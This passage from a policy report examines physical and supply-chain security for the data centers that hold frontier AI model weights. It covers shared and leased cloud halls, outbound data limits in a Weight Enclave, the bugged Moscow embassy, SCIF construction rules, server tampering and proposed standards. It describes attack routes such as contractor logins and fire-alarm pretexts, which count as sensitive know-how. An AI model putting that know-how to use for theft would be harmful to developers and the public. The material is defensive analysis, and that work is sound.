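Attackers can also get in through shared building systems. RAND cites the breach of the retailer Target, which exposed the financial information of 110 million customers and began with the company's heating and cooling systems. The attackers reportedly used a login stolen from a cooling contractor. In a data center, someone who took over the cooling controls could overheat the servers without entering the hall. If several customers share the cooling system, a contractor working for one of them could expose them all.

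A shared login system at Microsoft failed in the Storm-0558 attack, when hackers obtained a Microsoft key that let them forge login tokens. RAND says they used it to get into the Outlook accounts of dozens of organizations. The hackers did not need to enter a data center, but a badge system that covers many sites could fail in the same way, and one stolen key would then open doors at all of them.

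Customers can do little to check or change any of this. A provider can't reasonably let thousands of customers tour its halls, since every tour would bring strangers close to other customers' machines. Even at Google, only 1 percent of employees get to visit a data center, according to the title of Wong's 2020 post. Stricter rules are also hard to negotiate, because if one customer in a shared hall wants to ban phones, the provider has to ban them for everyone who works there. In a separate room, the developer's rules affect only its own machines.

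### Leased halls

When a hyperscaler leases space, the building's owner may know little about what is inside. Google adds its own entry checks and cameras at leased sites and controls the network connections there. It says its documented controls apply to leased sites unless it states otherwise. AWS and Microsoft also lease data centers, but it is unclear how they divide security duties with their landlords.

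The landlord may still control the outer layers of the building, and leases commonly let the landlord enter the tenant's space in an emergency. An attacker could exploit this by setting off a fire alarm and arriving with the repair crew, so the tenant needs its own people on site at all hours to meet anyone who comes in.

When a developer rents computing in a hall that the cloud company leases, its security depends on its own contract with the cloud company and on the cloud company's contract with the landlord, to which the developer is not a party. The simplest remedy is to require that the weights run only in buildings the cloud company owns.

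Even this may not satisfy the wording of RAND's SL3 rule against relying on the building owner for security, because Anthropic would be relying on Google to secure its weights in buildings that Google owns. RAND probably didn't mean to exclude Google's guards, because the same list allows weights in a dedicated cloud network. A later edition could settle this by distinguishing ordinary landlords from cloud companies that run their own security.

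### One model in several clouds

Frontier developers now sell the same model through competing clouds. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it said businesses could build on the model through OpenAI's own interface, Microsoft Azure or Amazon Bedrock. AWS followed on September 8 with *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra is now generally available on Amazon Bedrock* (2026), and Microsoft offers the model through Foundry, its platform for AI models. AWS says Bedrock's own inference engine runs the model, which suggests that a copy of the weights is on AWS machines.

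A cloud company can sell access to a model without holding a copy of its weights. Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry is now generally available* describes two versions of the service. In one, Claude runs on Azure; in the other, customers buy through Microsoft but Anthropic hosts the model. Counting the clouds that sell a model can therefore overstate how many companies hold its weights.

Even in the Azure version, Anthropic runs the model. This gives it more control over the software than if Microsoft ran the model, but Anthropic still does not guard the data center.

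The number of copies also grows within each cloud, because each additional region or data zone needs machines that hold the weights. Providers serve customers from nearby regions to reduce delays, and some customers need their data to stay in a particular country. Anthropic offers a US data zone on Azure to meet that need.

A simple calculation shows the cost of this spread. Suppose the weights are in 60 buildings, for example two in each of ten regions at three cloud companies. If each building independently has a 1 percent chance of a successful theft in a year, the chance of at least one theft is:

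1 − 0.99⁶⁰ ≈ 45 percent

With three buildings, it would be about 3 percent. The 1 percent figure is an assumption, and real risks aren't independent, because one flaw can affect every site a company runs. An attacker will also look for the weakest of the 60 buildings, so that building's security matters more than the average.

To limit the spread of copies, RAND's SL3 list requires several people, including a senior executive, to approve each authorized copy of the full weights, such as one for a new data center. It also requires the number of copies to be fixed in advance. But cloud services automatically load a model onto more machines when demand rises. An executive can't approve each of these loads, so a workable version of the rule would require approval for each building and cap the number of machines there that can load the model.

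### The Weight Enclave

Thiergart and colleagues start from the opposite arrangement, a Weight Enclave that holds the machines that train and run the model and the machines researchers use to study its internal workings. A developer may have several enclaves, each in a single facility, but no network may connect them directly.

Only software that the developer has tested and cryptographically signed may run inside, so researchers can't write new code and run it there immediately, as they do for much of their work today. Experiments that don't need the weights, including those an AI system writes and runs by itself, take place in confined environments elsewhere on the protected network.

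The most distinctive measure is a limit on how fast data can leave the enclave. Hardware at the boundary enforces the limit, so an attacker who controls all the software inside can't exceed it. The limit works even if nobody notices the theft, but it relies on the weights being much larger than the answers and results that legitimately leave.

The draft doesn't specify how low to set the limit, but RAND gives several examples, which the table compares with two faster connections. The smaller copy is based on RAND's advice to assume that the useful part of a model is at least ten times smaller than the full weights, because a thief could store each weight less precisely or take only part of the model. The last column assumes four bytes of text per token.

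| Outbound limit | Time to move 1 terabyte | Time to move 100 gigabytes | Text it could carry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 13 minutes | 31 million tokens per second |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 9 days | 31,000 tokens per second |
| 50 gigabytes a month (RAND, SL5) | 20 months | 2 months | 4,800 tokens per second |
| 5 percent of a 1-terabyte model a year (RAND, SL4) | 20 years | 2 years | 400 tokens per second |
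| 400 kilobytes an hour (RAND, SL3, for one type of access) | 285 years | 29 years | 28 tokens per second |

For a one-terabyte model, the SL5 figure is 12 times looser than the SL4 figure, and the two match only for a 12-terabyte model. Because the levels are cumulative, the SL4 limit would still apply to network connections at SL5, while SL5's 50 gigabytes also covers drives and paper that people carry out. Two months is still short for a top-priority state operation, which can last several years, so a developer with a smaller model would need a lower total.

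RAND's experts argued heatedly about such limits. Some considered them incredibly useful and thought they would barely affect legitimate work, while others thought they would be ineffective and very harmful to that work. The table suggests that both groups could be right about different uses. A limit of 400 tokens per second is plenty for a few researchers reading text but far too low for a busy commercial service.

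Thiergart and colleagues suggest ways to send less data out of the enclave. The enclave could remove a model's intermediate reasoning before sending out the answer, or combine many results into a summary. A powerful model could also send out only a plan for an experiment, which less capable models outside would carry out.

Drives and encryption keys still need other protection. The limit also has to cover every connection that leaves the enclave, because a forgotten maintenance link for the cooling system could bypass it. Such gaps are easier to prevent in a dedicated hall than in a shared one, where the provider needs its own connections to monitor and manage the machines.

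### Training at more than one site

A low bandwidth limit makes it very hard to train one model across several enclaves. During training, machines calculate a correction for every weight and then combine their results. For a model with a terabyte of weights, a full set of corrections can also take up about a terabyte. The machines might update the model every 30 seconds, but a single exchange between sites over a 1-megabit-per-second connection would take 93 days.

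The draft requires anything over the limit to travel on encrypted physical media. Thiergart and colleagues offer one speculative example, in which sites train separately by reinforcement learning (the model attempts tasks and learns from its scores) and swap drives once a day. DiLoCo, a method Google DeepMind published in 2023, lets groups of machines train separately for about 500 updates between synchronizations. But at 2,880 updates a day, they would still need almost six exchanges a day, and the original tests used models far smaller than today's frontier models.

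RAND's SL5 list would rule out even the daily one-terabyte drive. It allows only media that hold at most a hundredth of the full weights, and no more than 50 gigabytes a month in total. A terabyte a day is about 600 times the monthly limit. RAND makes an exception for moving the weights inside special protected hardware, but not for training data of this kind. The two documents therefore conflict on whether SL5 training at several sites is possible.

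Thiergart and colleagues list among their main open questions whether encrypted long-distance links are safe from the most capable states. If somebody could show that they are, couriers might be unnecessary. Until then, a developer that wants SL5 for a large training run needs one site big enough for the whole run.

### Serving the public

Public serving conflicts more directly with RAND's SL5 limit. In Anthropic's announcement, a software testing company reports serving "millions of tokens per minute" with Claude on Azure. If only one million of those tokens were output, this one customer would need about 530 kilobits per second before compression, more than three times the limit.

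RAND says more research is needed before developers can serve commercial models at SL5. The tamper-resistant hardware it proposes is modeled on the sealed modules that banks use, which can sign a message with a key but never reveal the key. An AI version would answer questions but have no function for exporting the weights, so the developer could let it send out much more text.

RAND knows of no device of this kind, and building one would be difficult. A large model runs on many accelerators that have to exchange data quickly, so the sealed devices would need fast connections to one another. Operators also want to copy a model onto more machines when demand rises, and a thief could misuse any function that allows this. If customers can train the model further, the device has to prevent them from gradually working out the weights from the results.

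The draft allows lower-risk models to run outside the enclave, so a developer could keep its most capable model inside for internal research and sell less dangerous ones through ordinary clouds. But it would give up sales of its best product. AWS describes Astra as OpenAI's most capable model to date, and customers could buy it on Bedrock within days of its launch.

### Clouds for classified work

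Hyperscalers have built to a higher standard before. AWS opened its first Top Secret region for the CIA in 2014 and later added regions for Secret data. Microsoft runs separate Azure clouds for both levels. Google offers an isolated version of its cloud, Google Distributed Cloud, which agencies can install in their own buildings. GovCloud ranks below these because it handles sensitive but unclassified data.

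Many agencies share the AWS and Microsoft classified regions, so a shared cloud can be highly secure if the provider restricts who the other customers are and the staff hold government clearances. An ordinary commercial region can't restrict its customers this way, because it is open to almost anyone with a credit card.

Thiergart and colleagues plan to build the complete SL5 Standard on Impact Level 6, the Pentagon's requirements for Secret data in commercial clouds. AWS and Microsoft already have clouds authorized at that level, so they would already meet some of the standard's requirements. The standard would also require additional measures, such as the outbound limit and special accelerators.

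These regions provide much weaker evidence about size. The number of accelerators they contain is not public. By contrast, Amazon said in October 2025 that Project Rainier, the computing cluster it built for Anthropic, had nearly 500,000 of its Trainium2 chips across several US data centers. An agency that only wants to run Claude on classified documents needs a tiny fraction of that. New hardware has also often reached government regions later than commercial ones, which would be a serious drawback for a developer training its next frontier model.

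The gap may narrow, as Amazon announced plans in November 2025 to spend up to $50 billion on nearly 1.3 gigawatts of AI and supercomputing capacity for the US government, with construction to start in 2026. That is only slightly more than one gigawatt-scale campus, and Amazon will divide it among its Top Secret, Secret and GovCloud regions. If a third went to the classified regions, they would gain more than 400 megawatts, and building that capacity would be the best test so far of whether SCIF rules work anywhere near the size of a frontier campus.

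A classified region protects only the copy of the weights inside it. If the weights of Claude's national security versions also run in commercial regions, a thief will target a less guarded building there.

### The case for the shared cloud

A developer that leaves the shared cloud also loses the provider's security staff, who are hard to replace. At SL4, RAND calls for a security team of about 100, including at least ten people with hands-on experience with hackers of state-level ability. For SL5 it adds a group like Google's Project Zero to search for unknown software flaws. A developer would have to build such a team from scratch, while Google already employs one and can spread the cost over all its customers.

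For a developer building its own data center, experience is probably harder to get than money. If each of the 100 people cost $500,000 a year, the team would cost $50 million a year, which is small compared with the price of a large AI campus. A hyperscaler's staff have run many buildings for years, and they can use what they learn from an attack on one customer to protect the rest. A developer's first data center has new guards, new procedures and no past incidents to learn from.

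Hyperscalers also control more of their hardware. Google designs its own server boards and the security chips that verify its devices. A developer that buys standard servers has to rely on whatever protection the manufacturer included.

RAND thinks small and medium-sized organizations are probably better off relying on large, trusted security platforms. It expects extremely well-resourced organizations to benefit more from adding their own measures to existing systems. The leading AI developers now belong in the second group, but RAND's advice is to add to those systems rather than leave them.

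A dedicated hall on a hyperscaler's campus would fit that advice. The provider would manage the fence, guards and hardware. The developer would post its own people at the inner door, set the rules on phones and visitors, hold the encryption keys and control the cable that carries data out. The developer would still have to trust the provider's senior managers, who run everything outside that door. A developer unwilling to do so needs its own building. For most other developers, a dedicated hall run by an experienced provider would probably be safer than the first data center they operate themselves.

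## Construction crews, suppliers and delivered equipment

Before a data center is running and protected by guards, badge readers and shielded racks, thousands of builders work inside it, and trucks deliver equipment that other companies built and packed. At this stage, someone could seal a device into a wall or add one to a circuit board. The regular sweeps that RAND recommends may never find it, because searchers can't look inside a concrete column.

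### The US embassy in Moscow

The best-known case is the US embassy office building in Moscow. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cleaning the Bug House* reports that construction began in 1979 with Soviet workers and materials. A 1972 agreement let Soviet factories cast the concrete parts in advance, which the Los Angeles Times' *Millions Needed to Salvage New U.S. Moscow Embassy* describes as a "very substantial opportunity" to plant bugs.

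Heritage Foundation's *The Crisis of Security at State* quotes the State Department's security chief telling Congress in 1987, "We knew the Soviets were going to bug us." He said his department had a strategy for finding the devices.

The strategy failed. In *Embassy Moscow*, Hyde (1990), a member of Congress, states that the Soviet defector Victor Sheymov revealed the bugging plan in 1980 and that US investigators confirmed it in 1982 and 1983. Construction nevertheless continued until 1985.

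The KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, had hidden listening devices in the building's structure. Workers also mixed loose diodes, wrenches and pipes into the concrete. Electronic scanners and metal detectors react to these objects much as they do to a real device, so searchers couldn't tell which signals came from devices. Sheymov said the KGB planned several rounds of different sensor systems, so finding one didn't mean there were no others. Engineers eventually worried that digging out more devices would weaken the building.

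| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Original estimate for the whole complex | $75–100 million |
| Funds appropriated by April 1987 | $192 million |
| Removing the devices and meeting security standards (1987 estimate) | $90 million |
| Replacing the top three or five floors (1990 estimates) | $202 million or $225 million |
| Demolishing and rebuilding (1990 estimate) | $270 million |
| Finishing the bugged building and adding a secure annex (1990 estimate) | $320–350 million |
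| Renovating the old embassy in the meantime | $35 million |

The bugs caused only part of the overrun. *Overseas Construction* (1987), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, also attributes it to slow Soviet work and poor materials. The later estimates are uncertain, and GAO's *U.S. Embassy, Moscow* (1990) states that $270 million might be too low.

President Reagan decided in 1988 to demolish the building, but Congress argued about the options for years. The United States eventually replaced the top two floors with four secure ones. The building opened in 2000, 27 years after the project began.

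The Soviet state controlled the workers and factories in Moscow. No foreign rival has that control at a campus in Texas, so the case is weak evidence of how likely such an attack is there. It is much better evidence of how hard the damage is to undo, because US specialists expected the bugs, had years to search and still couldn't make the building safe.

In a server hall, a device in the wall would be more useful for collecting signals from machines that handle cryptographic keys, or for tapping a cable, than for recording speech.

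Data center builders order complete electrical rooms and cooling units from factories and connect them on site. If nobody the owner of an AI campus trusts has watched the factory, the owner faces the same problem the United States had with precast concrete for its Moscow embassy. A member of Congress quoted by the Los Angeles Times (1987) called it a big mistake to let Soviet contractors cast parts away from the embassy site, where Americans couldn't inspect the work.

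### What ICD 705 requires during construction

The US government requires a construction security plan for every sensitive compartmented information facility (SCIF). Under the National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Technical Specifications for Construction and Management of Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2021), a site security manager writes the plan, and an accrediting official must approve it before the building contract is awarded. The manager then inspects the site periodically and reports any deviation from the plan within three business days.

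The other rules depend heavily on where the building is. The middle columns of the table below combine these specifications with the Intelligence Community's *Physical and Technical Security Standards for Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2010).

| Measure | SCIF in the United States | SCIF abroad | SL5 Standard's facilities chapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction security plan | Required | Required | Not mentioned |
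| Builders | US companies using citizens or permanent residents, with exceptions | Mostly US citizens; cleared staff for finish work | No rule |
| Watching the site | Access control; searches and vehicle checks optional | Guards, plus trained observers for uncleared workers | No rule |
| Building materials | No special rules | Random selection, secure transport and locked storage | No rule |

Finish work, such as closing walls, sealing wallboard and painting, gets special treatment because it hides whatever is behind the surface. In countries with a high technical threat, workers need Top Secret clearances to do this work on SCIFs outside diplomatic compounds.

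Uncleared workers can still do some of the rougher work abroad, such as installing major utilities, if construction surveillance technicians watch them. These technicians hold Top Secret clearances and know both the building trades and how people hide devices. Their duties include watching crews fill in the trenches over utility lines.

The rules for materials are meant to keep suppliers from knowing which items will go into the SCIF. In the more dangerous countries, cleared staff may pick up to 25 percent of the general building materials at random for the SCIF. They may use more only if they can inspect each item. Materials that can't be inspected usually come from US suppliers, either under constant escort or in containers that reveal tampering. If the escort loses sight of a shipment, the builders can't use it in the SCIF. Buyers may instead purchase materials that can't be inspected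 locally, off the shelf, from a randomly chosen supplier who doesn't know what they are for.

A campus in the United States would fall under the much lighter domestic rules, which make sense for an ordinary SCIF. But an OC5 operation could recruit a builder in Texas as well as one abroad, so a developer that wants SL5 protection has good reason to adopt some of the overseas rules.

### What the SL5 Standard leaves open

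The facilities chapter by Thiergart and colleagues describes the finished enclosure but not how to build it securely. Because the draft adopts only part of ICD 705, a developer could leave out the construction security plan and still claim to follow the draft.

The draft's other rules do not clearly fill this gap. The escort rule applies to Red Zones, and a half-built hall may not count as one, so an electrician could work there without an escort shortly before it opens. The draft also requires screening for outside staff who develop hardware or have access to critical components, but does not extend this requirement to construction crews.

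Under ICD 705, one person writes the security plan and another approves it. Thiergart and colleagues allow the site security manager to accredit the building, so the person who reports deviations could also decide whether they matter, though they ask in their appendix whether self-certification provides meaningful assurance. Requiring a construction security plan and having someone other than its author approve it would be a simple improvement.

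The rules may also change during construction. *ICD 705 POA&M Rescission* (2026), an article by the property services firm Cushman & Wakefield, reports that the 2021 specifications still apply but that the government expects to replace them. Accredited buildings may have to meet the new version too.

### Thousands of builders

AP reported in September 2025 that more than 6,000 people commuted each day to the Stargate construction site in Abilene, Texas. Meta expected about 5,000 workers at the peak of construction on its Louisiana campus. xAI says it built the first version of its Colossus data center in Memphis in 122 days, although it started with an existing factory building.

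ICD 705 lets the site security manager set the ratio of escorts to workers. At one escort for every ten workers, a crew of 6,000 would need 600 escorts, and a private company would struggle to find that many people with the right training.

A more practical approach is to separate general construction from finish work. Ordinary crews could build the shell, the roof and the Black Zones. A much smaller, vetted crew could then close the walls of the Red Zone and install its cables, with trained observers present. The owner could also photograph every wall and trench before workers close it. Photographs won't reveal a device inside a concrete part, but later inspectors could compare them with the finished building.

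Construction crews change with each phase, so the owner has less time to vet each worker than to vet a technician who will stay for years. Restricting what each crew can reach, and giving detailed plans of the Red Zone only to people who need them, may improve security more than a longer background check.

### Transformers, batteries and cooling

The consultancy Wood Mackenzie estimated in August 2025 that imports would supply about 80 percent of US power transformers that year. Many come from friendly countries such as Mexico and South Korea, so "foreign-made" is a poor measure of risk. Gladstone claimed more broadly in TIME that many critical data center components come mostly or only from China.

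Power equipment normally has no access to model weights, so tampering with it mainly threatens availability. An electrical transformer is mostly steel, copper and insulation, and an attacker could remotely control only the electronics attached to it. Batteries, backup power systems and cooling pumps have similar controllers. An owner can reduce the risk by keeping these controllers off the internet and away from the network that carries the weights. A hidden cellular radio would defeat that separation because it provides its own connection.

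In May 2025, Reuters reported that US experts who take apart imported equipment had found undocumented communication devices of this kind, including cellular radios, in some Chinese-made solar inverters and batteries. The report relied on two unnamed people and didn't identify the manufacturers or the number of devices found. China's embassy in Washington rejected the allegation as a smear. The US Department of Energy responded that undocumented functions may not be malicious, but that buyers need to know what their equipment can do.

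The story was about the power grid, but AI campuses also install large batteries. Without a published technical analysis, outsiders can't tell whether the radios were meant for sabotage or remote maintenance, or were left over from another version of the product. The story doesn't show that anyone has sabotaged an AI data center, but it is a good reason to open and inspect a few units before installing the rest.

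ICD 705's method of buying off the shelf from a randomly chosen supplier doesn't work for large power transformers, because manufacturers build them to order and know who the customer is. Rejecting a suspicious transformer also means a long wait for a replacement. An owner could instead send an inspector to the factory during assembly, buy the control electronics from a supplier it trusts, and have them installed separately.

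Thiergart and colleagues list availability as one of SL5's goals, but they don't specify whether their supply chain rules cover power and cooling equipment. The rules should cover at least the controllers that could shut down a data hall.

### From the factory to the rack

Servers are a more direct route to the weights. An attacker only needs time alone with a shipment to tamper with them, even if the manufacturer has done nothing wrong. In 1984, US investigators found that the Soviets had also bugged typewriters from an unprotected shipment to the Moscow embassy, and that the machines had leaked information for years.

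In August 2025, Reuters reported, citing unnamed sources, that US authorities had hidden location trackers in shipments of AI servers that they feared would end up in China, sometimes inside the servers. Dell, one of the server makers mentioned, said it was not aware of such a program. If the report is right, a state can already add devices to AI servers in transit, although a tracker is much simpler than hardware that steals keys.

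To prevent this, an owner needs a chain of custody (a record of who controlled the equipment at every stage) and a way to detect tampering on arrival. The table compares the SL5 draft with Google's June 2024 overview.

| Stage | SL5 Standard | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing suppliers | Inventory ranked by criticality; lists of qualified bidders and manufacturers; continuous assessment | Vets component vendors and audits security features with them |
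| Suppliers' own suppliers | Security rules passed down through contracts | Not described |
| Design | Custom development where the supply risk is unacceptable | Own server boards, network equipment and security chips |
| Transport | Tamper protection, but no specific custody rule | Not described |
| Arrival | Physical inspection before first use and periodically afterward | Electronic identity checks; physical inspection not described |

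Google's Titan security chip makes it hard to swap in a counterfeit server, and AWS uses its own security chip in its Nitro servers. But a genuine server keeps its valid identity even if someone adds a part to it. If the part only intercepts data and never changes the firmware, an electronic check may not detect it.

To close this gap, Thiergart and colleagues suggest inspecting critical hardware with X-rays, materials analysis and electrical tests. An inspector needs a trustworthy sample for comparison, and an X-ray is unlikely to reveal a small change inside a chip. The draft relies on chip makers to prevent that kind of tampering during design and manufacturing. It mentions the Trusted Foundry program, through which the US government buys chips from approved makers, but private companies generally can't use it without a government contract.

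The draft doesn't specify how many servers or accelerators to inspect physically, and it requires testing the security features of only a sample of accelerators. If a developer examined 1 percent of a delivery of 100,000 accelerators and an attacker had altered 100 of them, the sample would have about a 63 percent chance of including at least one altered unit. If the attacker had altered only ten, the chance would fall to about 10 percent. Sampling is therefore much better at finding a problem that affects a whole batch than at finding a few machines altered in transit.

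Examining every accelerator may be feasible. At ten minutes each, 100,000 would take about 16,700 hours, roughly a year's work for eight people. The owner could examine every accelerator in the Weight Enclave and a sample of the rest.

A developer with several sites can also hinder an attacker by deciding at the last moment which racks go to the enclave, much as overseas SCIF builders choose their materials at random. An attacker who altered ten of 100,000 machines would have less than a 10 percent chance of getting at least one into an enclave of 1,000.

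## Proposals for stricter standards and who would enforce them

US law doesn't generally require the private owner of an AI campus to check builders and suppliers, though the owner would have to arrange most of these checks before construction starts. WilmerHale's *Data Center Security*, a November 2026 guide for developers, lists federal rules that already affect data centers: reviews of foreign investment and nearby real estate, a Justice Department program on sensitive data, and export controls. These rules restrict who can own, supply or use a site, and have little to do with its walls or guards.

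Several organizations have proposed ways to fill this gap. Some want to write a standard and others want the government to build secure sites itself, but most don't specify who would check the result.

### Preparing for SL5 without requiring it

The SL5 Task Force asks developers to do the slow work early enough to have the option of operating at SL5 by 2028 or 2029. It doesn't ask them to operate at that level now. It allows six months for the switch to SL5, while an earlier project page, the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, gave a goal of three to six months.

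Under this plan, a site could have shielded walls and mantraps while staff still worked under ordinary rules. The developer would activate SL5 by cutting outside network connections, restricting entry and requiring two people in every Red Zone. Six months is tight even for these steps, because the developer would also have to interview and clear everyone who needs unescorted access.

The task force has no power over developers, so it relies on persuasion and on the security staff who take part in its work. It also plans to build prototypes and propose joint research with government agencies such as DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The Institute for Security and Technology thinks developers will probably automate AI research before anyone reaches SL5 on the current path. If so, the models that most need SL5 protection will run in buildings that can't provide it.

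Sella Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes that the US government build the first such sites. Nevo, the lead author of RAND's 2024 study, argues that companies will spend too little on security because they bear only part of the harm. For example, if a foreign state plants a backdoor in a model for use in wartime, the developer's peacetime profits don't suffer. A company may also fall behind if it invests heavily in security and its rivals don't.

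Nevo's sprint would take two to three years, with the White House coordinating the agencies involved. The plan for buildings has three steps:

1. The Pentagon, the Department of Energy and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards institute NIST, study whether SL5 is feasible and whether any existing buildings could be refitted.
2. The Pentagon or the Department of Energy sets up small pilot sites that run models but don't train them.
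3. The government and private companies build full-scale sites for tens of billions of dollars. The government owns them, and they operate much like the Department of Energy's national laboratories.

The pilots are probably the most valuable part, because they would show how much repairs slow down in a shielded hall under a two-person rule. They could also house a model whose developer discovers only after training that it needs much stronger protection. Moving a finished model is far quicker than hardening a campus, although an attacker might have copied the weights before the move. The pilots wouldn't train models, so they would reveal little about how to secure a large training run.

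Nevo also wants the government to release some of its anti-tamper technology, which it has been reluctant to share. That technology could help with tamper protection for accelerators, one of the least developed parts of the SL5 Standard. Nevo suggests exceptions to employment law to allow deeper vetting of staff, and cites the nuclear regulator's rules as a precedent.

The sprint would include quarterly exercises in which the National Security Agency (NSA), US Cyber Command and the CIA attack important AI systems using break-ins, previously unknown software flaws and insiders' credentials. The operator would have to fix critical weaknesses quickly. Such an exercise would be much better evidence of a site's security than a published list of its cameras and locks. Nevo leaves open whether the government should require the security measures themselves, offer incentives for them or leave adoption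 to companies.

### A phased standard, an overlay and a new federal sector

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, recommends that governments develop a standard in phases. Its paper *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, which draws on input from 21 experts, proposes starting with current best practices and working up to protection against sophisticated states. This would let a government set a baseline without waiting for research on the hardest problems.

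Phasing in standards works less well for physical security than for software, because an owner may not be able to upgrade a campus built to the first phase's requirements. IAPS acknowledges that some security features have to be included from the outset. The first phase would therefore need to require owners to design campuses so that they can be upgraded for later phases.

IAPS also wants governments to fund research on leaking signals, tampered hardware and weight theft. It suggests that DARPA hire two program managers, one for AI hardware security and one for the physical supply chain.

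IAPS's proposal for sharing reports of incidents and near misses could matter just as much for physical security. IAPS notes that OpenAI didn't notify the authorities of a 2023 breach because it judged that the attacker acted alone and had no links to a foreign government. If companies also reported attempted break-ins and planted devices, the people writing standards would have better evidence of how often these happen.

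The Foundation for American Innovation proposes an overlay on NIST's high-impact controls, which NIST selects for systems whose failure could have severe or catastrophic effects. Data center owners would start from these controls and document where AI hardware needs something different. The foundation's near-term advice is mostly about network and data security, such as isolating the small controllers that manage servers and treating checkpoint storage as highly sensitive.

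The high-impact set already requires an additional access check for rooms that contain the system, as well as intrusion alarms and visitor records. But it leaves out the NIST catalog's control against signal leakage, so an overlay would have to add it. The foundation's analysis covers only training sites with one owner and one tenant, so it doesn't address the shared clouds where developers sell access to their models.

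*Securing the Stack* (2026), from the American Security Project, a think tank, calls for the government to designate AI data centers as critical infrastructure. The United States recognizes 16 critical infrastructure sectors, including energy and water, each with a lead federal agency. AI data centers would become the 17th, under the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The designation would apply only to large sites, using the threshold in a July 2025 executive order on data center permits, which is more than 100 megawatts of new electricity demand.

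The American Security Project focuses mainly on keeping computing available during attacks, power failures and extreme weather, though it also covers theft by insiders. It points out that no federal rule requires background checks for everyone with access to an AI data center. Federal cloud rules include physical security, but they don't apply to most privately owned infrastructure.

The report's summary calls for federal baselines for physical and cyber security, but its detailed recommendations would have CISA publish only minimum cybersecurity standards, so an owner would not know what physical protections to build. Designation wouldn't automatically make such standards binding, because a lead agency generally needs separate legal authority to regulate private companies. It would more immediately provide a clear federal contact and stronger grounds for requiring incident reports.

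### What officials have published

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for new technical standards for high-security AI data centers. Almost a year later, the American Security Project reported that the government hadn't produced them.

NIST published a related draft, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (SP 800-239), on July 27, 2026, and accepted comments until September 25. The draft confirms that AI data centers lack established security standards (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026). But it covers only the computing environment, which it divides into zones for computing, storage, access and management. It leaves the perimeter, the building, power and cooling controls, suppliers and staff to a separate "correlative initiative".

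The draft therefore gives very little guidance on designing a fence or a server hall. Its most relevant details are that some high-security sites may limit how fast data enters and leaves, and that some may need physically isolated networks. Guo and Tomlinson also write that confidential computing keeps data isolated even from the data center's operators. The memory bus attacks show that this claim is too strong for operators who control both the host software and the hardware.

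Private companies can use the NIST document voluntarily. Even a final version would only lay the groundwork for later guidelines.

In May 2026, the European standards body ETSI published *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Security requirements for an Artificial Intelligence Computing Platform* (TS 104 033), a specification for designers of AI computing platforms in data centers and at smaller local sites. The specification covers access control, encryption, logging, recovery and the separation of customers who share accelerators, according to Help Net Security's *ETSI sets security requirements for AI data centers and cloud platforms*. It includes a module for detecting hardware abnormalities but has no section on the building. A buyer could use it to choose equipment but would need another standard for the site.

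In the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026, Congress directed the Pentagon to develop cyber and physical security requirements for companies that supply its AI systems and to write them into its purchasing rules. According to the American Security Project, the act also requires a study, due by December 2026, on deterring cyberattacks against defense data systems and their supporting infrastructure.

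The House's defense bill for fiscal year 2027 would bar companies that lease military land for commercial data centers from using certain circuit boards and chips, according to Newsmax's *Army Warns House Bill Jeopardizes Data Center Plans* (2026). The Pentagon considers these parts risky because of where they were made. The Army warned that the ban could endanger more than $1.3 billion in planned private investment.

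The House passed its bill in July, but the Senate failed to open debate on it in a 50–46 vote (MeriTalk, *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*, 2026). On December 1, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) described lawmakers still pushing to add stricter chip export controls to the year-end bill. The land provision was therefore not law at that point.

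A separate Senate bill, S. 5601, would require the Pentagon's largest AI suppliers to report how they vet staff, control access, and prevent theft of model weights. Suppliers would have to recertify this information at least every 90 days and report acute national security risks within 72 hours, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026). A Republican and a Democrat introduced the bill on September 29, and the Senate referred it to the Armed Services Committee. If it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

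### Guidance from industry and engineers

One of the Security Industry Association's 12 principles for data centers is "proportionate security friction", meaning that a control should inconvenience people only as much as the risk justifies. If two measures offer the same protection at the same total cost, the owner should choose the less disruptive one. The principle is sensible, but an owner that rules out state-level attackers will find most SL5 measures disproportionate.

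The principle of streamlining conflicts more directly with the SL5 Standard. The association advises owners to use fewer brands and models because simpler systems are easier to maintain, but Thiergart and colleagues require two suppliers for the encryption devices on links between sites. Streamlining reduces everyday mistakes, while the SL5 rule protects against an attacker that few commercial sites plan for.

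*From Hot Aisles to Hyperscale, SIA Decodes Data Center Jargon* (Bosch, 2026) describes the association's newer guide, which helps security contractors understand data center terms and equipment. The guide is useful for training, but it is not a construction standard.

Comer and Young (2026), in *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, apply a method developed at MIT called System-Theoretic Process Analysis. Comer is at RAND and Young is at a consulting firm. They begin with the losses an owner can't accept, map the steps the data center has to carry out, and remove every step and feature it doesn't need. They then define what each remaining person or machine must do, and what it must never do. They compare the resulting data center to a factory, with these features:

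- The site works intermittently and tolerates delays.
- Its software is fixed, and it has no outside network.
- Its equipment is custom-built for one purpose.
- Few materials can enter.
- Very few people work on site.

Comer and Young conclude that adding controls to a general-purpose data center has limited potential. This challenges the overlay approach, which starts from an existing list of controls. Their design prevents many problems from arising, since a hall with almost no staff needs fewer escorts and phone searches.

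The design would suit a long, planned computing job much better than a public chatbot. Researchers who change their code every day would also struggle with its fixed software. The method is a promising way to start a design, but the evidence for it is a short set of slides with praise from an unnamed executive, and nobody has yet shown that it produces a secure building.

### The proposals compared

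Where a proposal doesn't name a payer, the table assumes that the owner or supplier would bear the cost.

| Proposal | Attackers in scope | Physical content | Who pays | Who inspects | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL5 Task Force | OC5 | SCIF-style construction, shielding, two-person rule | Developers | The company's own security officer | No |
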